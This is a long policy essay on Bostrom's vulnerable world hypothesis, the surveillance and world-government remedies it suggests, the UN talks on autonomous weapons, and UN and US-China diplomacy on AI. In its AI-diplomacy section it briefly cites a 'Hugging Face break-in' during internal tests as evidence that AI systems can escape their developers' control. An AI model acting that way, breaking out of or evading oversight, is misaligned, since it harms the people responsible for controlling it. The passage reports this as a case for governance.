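The Baruch Plan would have put atomic energy under international control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether some future invention could make far stronger measures necessary: constant surveillance of everyone and an authority able to overrule any state.

### The urn of inventions

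Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it has been invented.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bombs turned out to need scarce materials, but Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. Szilard couldn't have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and he could hardly have warned them off without telling them why. Governments could have banned glass, but they could never have collected every pane. Among billions of people, some would have destroyed cities out of hatred,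 for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have widely varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, both of which are well short of extinction.

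Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials |
| Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first can destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation |
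| Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to release | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a reaction that destroys the Earth |

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If those five could make a germ that kills billions, one group's success would be enough to threaten civilisation.

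### Four remedies and a conditional conclusion

The world could restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals much more effectively, or govern states much more effectively. Bostrom thinks the first two can give only partial protection. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and stopping selected research would at best delay the danger.

Changing the motives of half of all would-be attackers would reduce the risk to civilisation only slightly. Suppose a new weapon lets an average person kill between a million and ten billion people, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers saves civilisation only if the original number was less than twice what it took to devastate the world. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, and the range covers four steps, so the risk falls by about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom's own estimate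 of the reduction is 5 to 10 per cent.

The remaining options are policing and governance. In the easy nukes case, only very effective policing could stop every would-be bomber. If states could safely strike first, preventing them from doing so would require an authority that can restrain them. A germ that could kill billions might require both, since one country that refused to police its own citizens would endanger everyone. Limiting a more severe form of global warming would require governance but little surveillance, because emissions build up slowly and governments can penalise polluters afterwards.

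Neither universal surveillance nor world government does much about hidden dangers. As Bostrom defines them, even perfectly coordinated governments would go ahead because they had miscalculated the risk. American scientists made a miscalculation in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons and it yielded 15.

He therefore claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The possibility that it is true is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures and doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

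In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom should have looked for new drawbacks as carefully as he looked for new benefits. Hanson also says he has not yet seen data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but a black ball would break from any earlier trend, so the lack of a trend is only mildly reassuring.

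### Could surveillance find the plotters?

Bostrom illustrates the policing remedy with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the feed, and an officer reviews anything suspicious. The officer can speak to the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The system would cost $140 a person each year, or about $1.1 trillion in total, roughly 1 per cent of world output.

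Plotters are so rare that false alarms could far outnumber them. Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass harm, and the software flags all of them but also 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | For each plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10,000 |
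| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 |

Better accuracy reduces false alarms proportionally, but setting a higher threshold for an alarm usually means missing more real cases. The security specialist Bruce Schneier made this point about the search for terrorists in an essay quoted in B2fxxx's *Bruce Schneier again* (2006). Even at 99.9999 per cent accuracy, his hypothetical system would raise 2,750 false alarms a day while looking for ten plots.

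A second stage of screening can narrow the list. If reviewers clear 99.9 per cent of the innocent people flagged and correctly keep 90 per cent of the plotters, 8,000 innocent people and 720 plotters remain, about 11 to one. But this works only if the reviewers have evidence that the software didn't. A farmer with a shed full of fertiliser may look suspicious to both. If the reviewers clear only 90 per cent of the innocent people, more than 1,100 remain for each plotter.

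The Panopticon would also assess people continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people each day, about 31 per cent of humanity would face at least one false alarm a year. If each false alarm took half an hour to review, the system would need 500,000 reviewers on duty every day.

Bostrom could accept most of this. He thinks the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed, which corresponds to the table's second row. A false alarm in his system might also lead only to a brief conversation. So false alarms make the Panopticon expensive and unpleasant, but not impossible.

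Missed plotters are the bigger problem. In the two-stage example, the system misses 80 of the 800 plotters. That might be tolerable if each could destroy a building, but not if each could destroy a city or start a pandemic. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching all 800, the system would need about a 99.987 per cent chance of catching each one.

Plotters would also try to deceive the surveillance system. Schneier's *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work* (2008) includes the objection that such systems catch only careless plotters, because careful ones supply misleading data. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that fraud detection works well because banks have orderly records and constant practice, and that terrorism analysts have neither. A camera on everybody's chest would supply much better evidence than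 phone records do, but there would still be few examples of people preparing to end civilisation with which to train the software.

### The case against concentrated authority

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the best-known argument against world government in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Twentieth-century totalitarian states ended because they were defeated in war or because their later leaders lost faith. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions starved. Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev's reforms got out of his control.

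Caplan thinks that the successors of totalitarian leaders softened their rule mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as Albania did, but then it would fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would face neither pressure, because there would be no better-run countries to compare it with and no rivals to fall behind.

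He puts the chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He says himself that these are guesses, and there is little history to base them on, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

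Caplan doubts that surveillance alone would make such regimes last longer, because they already controlled ordinary dissidents easily. The threat came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. But the Panopticon would record senior officials too, so it might well expose those sceptics before they reached the top.

A surveillance system can also do harm without a dictator. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency disclosed that staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception powers in 12 confirmed cases over the previous decade, several of which involved spying on partners or former partners. In 2004 and 2005, unidentified intruders used the wiretapping software in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A worldwide system would be a single target for insiders and intruders everywhere. Bostrom suggests reducing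 the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and by showing officials only the information they need. That would make abuse harder, but the bodies might not stay independent under a world government.

Separate states also make it possible to compare policies. North and South Korea started with much the same people and culture, so comparing them reveals a great deal about the effects of their governments' policies. Under a world government, nobody could make such a comparison. People also couldn't leave, as the legal scholar Ilya Somin points out in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. A state that mistreats its citizens today risks losing some of them to its neighbours.

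### The reply that catastrophe is also permanent

Defenders of stronger authority reply that extinction rules out every option, including undoing a bad government. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives, if humanity could otherwise last another million years at about its present size. The risk may be far higher. *The Time of Perils* (2025) cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent (1 − (5/6)^10).

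Together, the two sets of guesses suggest that the case for world government depends on how high the risk of catastrophe is without one. By Caplan's figures, moving from today's number of countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting world totalitarianism. If that outcome would be as bad as extinction, a world government would have to cut the thousand-year risk of catastrophe from 84 to about 59 per cent to make up for the added risk. This would mean halving the risk in each century, which is demanding but not absurd. But if the risk were only one in a thousand per century, it would total about 1 per cent over a thousand years, and even a government that eliminated it would add more risk than it removed.

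The reply is also weaker for disasters short of extinction. Europe lost perhaps a third or more of its people to the Black Death and recovered, so a catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's definition would be horrifying but probably not permanent.

Bostrom also suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, too little time to build one. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in panic. Caplan draws the opposite lesson from history in a 2008 post for Econlib, writing that few problems proved as intolerable as they had seemed and that exaggerated fears of doom could themselves lead to world government. Bostrom's co-editor Milan Ćirković adds, in *Metatechnological mapping and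 the Ye Wenjie effect*, that oppressive surveillance might create more people who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration comes from a novel, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

### Developing protective technology first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that a defence arrives before the threat. The order matters even if people will eventually invent everything. He would discourage laser methods of enriching uranium, for example, and encourage disease monitoring and better air filters.

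Somebody has to predict which inventions are dangerous. Ćirković thinks researchers could map possible technologies and their connections in advance. But a map drawn by the best experts of 1933 would have left out the atomic bomb. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, considered atomic energy "moonshine", and Szilard thought of the chain reaction on the same day he read about Rutherford's view.

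Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, emphasised the protective half more in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called the approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and preferred defences that don't need a central authority, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software.

Precautions against infection could stop a deliberate outbreak without anyone having to identify the attacker or watch the public. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once precautions block more than two-thirds of transmission. Filters and ultraviolet lamps that blocked half, and masks that blocked 40 per cent of the rest, would cut new infections per case to 0.9 (3 × 0.5 × 0.6). A germ as contagious as measles, which can infect about 15 people per case, would be much harder to stop, because precautions would have to block more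 than 93 per cent of transmission.

Defence fails where attackers keep the advantage no matter how far technology advances, as may be the case with nuclear explosions. Defence could also make a first strike more tempting, because a country with a good missile shield has less to fear from retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. Cheap clean energy would help greatly if global warming were more severe, but no defence protects against a danger that nobody suspects. Buterin didn't rely on defence alone for AI, and in January 2025 he suggested, as a fallback, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

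### Resilience and narrow mandates

Resilience means limiting the damage after prevention has failed. Finland has shelter places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Food is a weaker point for the world, because cereal stocks would cover less than four months of normal consumption and a nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years. Larger stocks and crops that tolerate cold would save lives whatever the cause of the disaster, so governments don't need to predict which dangerous technology will come next. But resilience couldn't cope with hundreds of separate attacks on cities, warming of 15°C or an experiment that destroyed the planet.

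Governments could also create bodies with narrow mandates. Bostrom recommends starting with narrow measures in biology, such as background checks for some laboratory staff, closer tracking of equipment, and limiting DNA synthesis to a small number of monitored companies. The law creating each body could list what it may inspect, give courts and outside auditors power over it, and make its powers expire unless legislators renew them.

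A narrow mandate also raises the proportion of plotters among the people monitored. If a million people work with the relevant equipment and 100 of the 800 plotters are among them, the 0.1 per cent error rate produces 1,000 false alarms, or ten for each plotter. The system would miss the other 700, which is acceptable only if they can't do much harm without the equipment. Such a body could help with worse global warming by checking emissions, and it could require independent scientists to review a risky experiment, though they might all make the same mistake. It would probably fail to prevent a safe first strike, because the states with the most to gain from attacking could also ignore it.

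None of these alternatives would work in the easy nukes case, because the materials are in every home and no shelter or filter can save a city. Bostrom is right that only something like the Panopticon could help there. But the Panopticon would probably fail too if a handful of missed plotters were enough to devastate civilisation.

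## The talks on autonomous weapons

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons. They still have not agreed that any new rules should be binding, even though the talks cover only one kind of weapon.

### From informal meetings to an agreed text

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began campaigning for a ban in April 2013. That November the convention's parties agreed to discuss the subject, and they held informal meetings each year from 2014 to 2016. Their Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to the UN's *Final report* (2025) on a later meeting. Any party can attend the group's meetings, and most delegations consist of diplomats, military lawyers and officers.

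In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, none of which bans anything. They state that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that governments should check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Countries that wanted a treaty kept proposing negotiations, but India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly blocked them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

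In November 2023 the parties got round this by asking the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature. The group would draft the contents first, leaving until later whether they would be legally binding. Opponents of a treaty could therefore help draft them without conceding that there should be a treaty.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years. The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised during the talks, and adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, includes his summary of the text. The text describes the weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and requires control and human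 judgement. It also covers responsibility and measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life.

### What counts as autonomy, and as control

Some autonomous weapons are fairly old and simple. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. The operator chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

The draft under discussion in early 2026 covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Each verb affects which weapons a rule would cover. If a weapon has to do all three, a government could argue that a drone falls outside the definition because a person identified a column of vehicles before the drone chose which one to hit. If selecting and attacking are enough, the definition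 also covers the automatic guns that warships have long used against incoming missiles. The word "lethal" is also a problem, because a weapon can wound people or destroy a power station without being designed to kill.

A narrow definition also allows a government to support a ban while giving up almost nothing. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons few armies would want. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, free of human control throughout its operation, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

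Governments also disagreed about what role people must have in the use of force. Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control" over each use. American military policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, which gives commanders more room to rely on the machine. The rolling text combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Italy's delegate described the September version as allowing people to exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". A government could claim that an engineer who programmed the list of targets months earlier had exercised them indirectly. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, which would make the requirement very hard to enforce.

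### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of new rules favour two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, would ban weapons whose effects the user can't adequately predict and weapons that target people. It would allow others but limit their targets, where and for how long they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. Under such limits, a Harpy might be lawful over a battlefield for an hour but not over a city for a day. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position and would also ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control.

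*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, was more cautious. Under it, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the draft would mainly have extended an existing rule to production, stockpiling and transfer. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would go much further, because humanitarian law allows armies to attack enemy soldiers.

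### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce wartime harm to civilians. The United States also opposes a binding instrument. It wants the group to work out in more detail how existing rules apply, and wants governments to voluntarily share what they do to comply. Israel argued in earlier sessions that existing law is sufficient and that the convention must balance humanitarian concerns against military necessity.

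Militaries have clear reasons to want autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is much harder to stop. Missile defences sometimes have only seconds to respond. A country that gave up autonomy while its enemy kept it could lose soldiers or ships.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the law was written for people who can judge a situation as it changes. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and call off an attack if the likely civilian harm becomes excessive. Both are difficult if the commander doesn't know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The ICRC's president warned in a 2025 speech, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, that the time left to set rules before these weapons are widely used was "rapidly shrinking". She also pointed to the risks of police forces and armed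 groups using them.

Accountability is the other main concern. Suppose a weapon's software mistakes a family's tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the family. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might be unable to convict the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. The state would still be responsible for any breach of the law, and a commander who launched a weapon without understanding it might already have failed in the duty to take precautions. Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already applies. But it doesn't specify how well a commander must understand a weapon or how long the weapon may operate unsupervised, and a treaty could settle both. Humanitarian law also applied to landmines before 1997, but many governments still found a specific ban clearer and easier to apply.

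### How the consensus rule shaped the text

When one state can block a decision, a text can only be as strong as the least willing state will accept. Russia is satisfied with existing law, so it loses little if talks collapse. Supporters of a treaty would get nothing from a collapse, so they have a reason to accept a weak text. Objectors also gain power as the deadline approaches, because nothing is final until the group adopts the whole report.

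Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Brazil said the text no longer mentioned the reliability, predictability and traceability of the weapons, and that it failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba said references to ethics had also been removed. The September text was therefore weakest on predictability and accountability, the two subjects that mattered most to those seeking a treaty.

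Brazil also said that every earlier version had included the missing references. But *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, says some participants had already complained before the March 2026 session that agreed language on the same three points had disappeared. The weakening therefore probably began well before the final week.

Vague wording also made agreement possible. France and Cuba both joined the consensus on the September text. France then said the text confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect it. Türkiye said on the last day that it was ready to join too, but it recorded its own understanding of the elements, according to a UN transcript.

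In return, the convention's supporters got every major military power to accept a text that requires control and human judgement. Singapore's delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using the weapons stayed out. This is a serious argument for patience, but it would justify waiting indefinitely if those states never intended to accept limits.

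### The November decision

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it start negotiating a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

Russia's objections to procedural rules forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, and the final talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on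 AI killer robots agree to more talks* gives the agreed word as "elaborate".

The decision gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The group's recommendation will presumably also need consensus, so the states that refused to commit in November could refuse again in 2028.

The group now has to produce an instrument, whatever its status, which is still more than Russia asked for in September, when it said the group should remain "a forum for discussions". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement". She also regretted that procedural disputes had prevented a review of how states were carrying out the existing convention, Anews reports. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, however, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of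 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

Support in the UN General Assembly for resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed since 2023. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against in 2024, but the United States and Israel have since joined them. The first resolution passed the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records. The full Assembly voted 166 to 3 in 2024, with 15 abstentions, and 164 to 6 in 2025, with 7 abstentions, according to UN records and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution calling for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according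 to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC also gives the figure of 163. These resolutions, like the Assembly's votes on civilian AI, don't bind states.

Around 100 countries favoured binding rules in November, but fewer have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By September 2026, 76 states had said so, including 70 parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties. If the convention decided by a two-thirds vote and every party took part, supporters would need 86 votes. They might find them among the other countries that favoured binding rules, but the consensus rule isn't the only reason there is no treaty.

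### Leaving the forum

Frustrated governments have left the convention's talks twice before. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them, and allowed up to nine years for some of the changes. That October Canada invited any willing government to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. The Oslo conference that drafted the ban could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

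Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When states at the convention's 2006 review conference would not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States did not attend the negotiations but influenced the treaty through its allies, some of which insisted on a clause that lets members take part in joint operations with countries that still use the weapons.

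Leaving the forum gave these governments clear bans within about 18 months. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, although the end of several wars and money for clearance also helped. Behaviour also changed in some countries that had not joined. The last American maker of cluster bombs stopped producing them in 2016, citing weak demand and the political climate.

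China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States never joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. According to a UN summary of a 2021 debate, Russia called cluster munitions legitimate weapons that were harmful only when misused, and India said it would keep using landmines to defend its borders until it had a technological substitute. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then withdrew from the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

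The separate treaty on cluster munitions may also have prevented a weaker rule that would have covered the major powers. In 2011 the United States proposed a protocol to the original convention that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, including more than two million American ones. About 50 states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, objected that the protocol would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable, and they used the consensus rule to defeat it. Russia and China have accepted no specific limits on these weapons since.

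Governments could try the same route for autonomous weapons, and In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some might. They could use a separate conference or the General Assembly, which decides by vote. Panama has also pointed to Article 8 of the existing convention, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. But that conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way the original convention was adopted, which in practice means by consensus. The possibility of a separate treaty gives supporters some leverage, because Russia, India and South Korea all say they want the subject to stay in Geneva. South Africa wants negotiations too, but has also warned against moving them elsewhere.

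A separate treaty would probably achieve less for autonomous weapons than it did for landmines. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own people whatever Russia or the United States does, but giving up autonomous weapons doesn't protect it from a neighbour that keeps them. Compliance would also be harder to check, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight, whereas inspectors can count mines as an army destroys them. A treaty among willing states could still stop its members from selling these weapons to armed groups and set a standard that other states might later adopt. Those benefits would be greatest if governments acted before many of them came to depend on the weapons.

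## AI diplomacy at the United Nations and between Washington and Beijing

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have produced a text that could become law, but governments have no comparable text on the risks of civilian AI. They have created two UN bodies to study and discuss the technology, written one European-led treaty on AI and human rights, and held a series of summits that ended in declarations. In September 2026, more than 20 governments asked for much more than this.

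### The bodies that already exist

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly adopted it by consensus. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

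The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Each year they must report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their findings are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and the resolution gives the panel no power to demand data from companies. The first report was due in July 2026, five months after the members' terms began, which left little time for more than a survey of published work.

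The consensus behind the panel soon broke down. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American complaint that the panel and the Dialogue are a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would help outsiders judge whether governments were influencing its findings.

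The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, it lasts up to two days, includes a presentation of the panel's report, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The first was held in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue is poorly suited to negotiation because speeches alone would take about 16 hours if each of the UN's 193 members spoke for five minutes.

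The AI summits are separate from the UN. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. The fourth summit met in New Delhi a year later. None of these declarations is legally binding.

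The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Parties must make sure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the treaty to public authorities but have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The treaty exempts national security and defence. A government could therefore comply fully while a company on its territory trained a dangerous model.

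| Body | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reviews existing research each year | None |
| Global Dialogue | Discusses policy for up to two days a year | None |
| AI summits | Produce declarations and company promises | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | Binds states that ratify it, after the first five ratifications |

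None of them can inspect a developer, test a model or order anyone to stop.

### The September proposals

During the General Assembly's main week of speeches in September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for international controls on frontier AI. The European Union and over 20 countries, including Ireland and Singapore, signed the call. China did not sign, according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*, and the United States opposes such controls.

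The declaration calls for mandatory, independent safety tests before companies deploy new models, and for international reporting of safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes this as a call for binding international oversight to replace companies' self-regulation. But the signatories committed only to exploring the institution, and the declaration leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold.

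Tests before deployment would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's internal tests. A duty to report incidents would have been more useful in that case, since it could cover models a company did not plan to release.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further on 26 September, telling the Assembly that governments should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He also suggested an institution to set technical standards, citing the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a common legal framework.

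Balakrishnan was worried about loss of control, terrorists making biological weapons, and severe political and economic disruption. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for the leading companies. He compared safeguards to brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast without crashing. He wanted every country, including those without advanced models of their own, to have a meaningful stake in the rules.

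A framework convention would be easier to join than the superintelligence treaty described earlier, but its specific duties may take a long time to follow. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and its first protocol with binding emission targets, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005. They adopted the ozone convention in 1985, and its Montreal Protocol took effect much sooner, in January 1989. If governments adopted an AI convention in 2028, its first binding protocol would take effect in about 2032 at the pace of the ozone treaties, or about 2041 at the pace of the climate treaties.

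An AI convention would lack the advantages that made CFCs easy to regulate. Its negotiators could save time by agreeing on incident reports and common tests in the main treaty and leaving limits on training for later.

### Why Washington refuses and Beijing agrees

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the same week that international discussion of AI must not drift towards global governance.

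Trump's main reason is the American lead. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he told reporters that he would rather not integrate the two countries' efforts, because "we're leading by a lot". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes the same behavior in a leader that is far enough ahead. International inspections would also fall mostly on American companies, which have the most secrets to lose.

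American officials also argue that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Trump fears that rules would hold back AI, which he considers almost entirely good. In Shenzhen in November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, but added that its "bad elements" needed careful management (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*).

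The argument from the American lead is incomplete because a lead over China does not protect the United States from its own AI systems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The objection to the UN is stronger, since an institution with 193 members is slow and can easily be drawn into unrelated quarrels. But the United States proposed the IAEA in 1953, when it also had a large lead.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should agree on a UN framework "at an early date" to protect peace and security. He criticised Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China, as an exclusive circle that forces countries to pick sides. He said every country should be free to choose AI products according to its own needs.

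China gives up little by taking its current position. Fu wanted the framework to rest on consensus, which would let China block any rule it disliked. China did not endorse the Finnish and Norwegian call, which contained specific demands about testing. It has asked the scientific panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI, a popular request among developing countries. Balakrishnan thinks China is determined to keep up because it missed the industrial revolution and then suffered a century of humiliation. China may still sincerely want safety rules, but no proposal that would slow down a Chinese company has yet tested this.

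### The channel between Washington and Beijing

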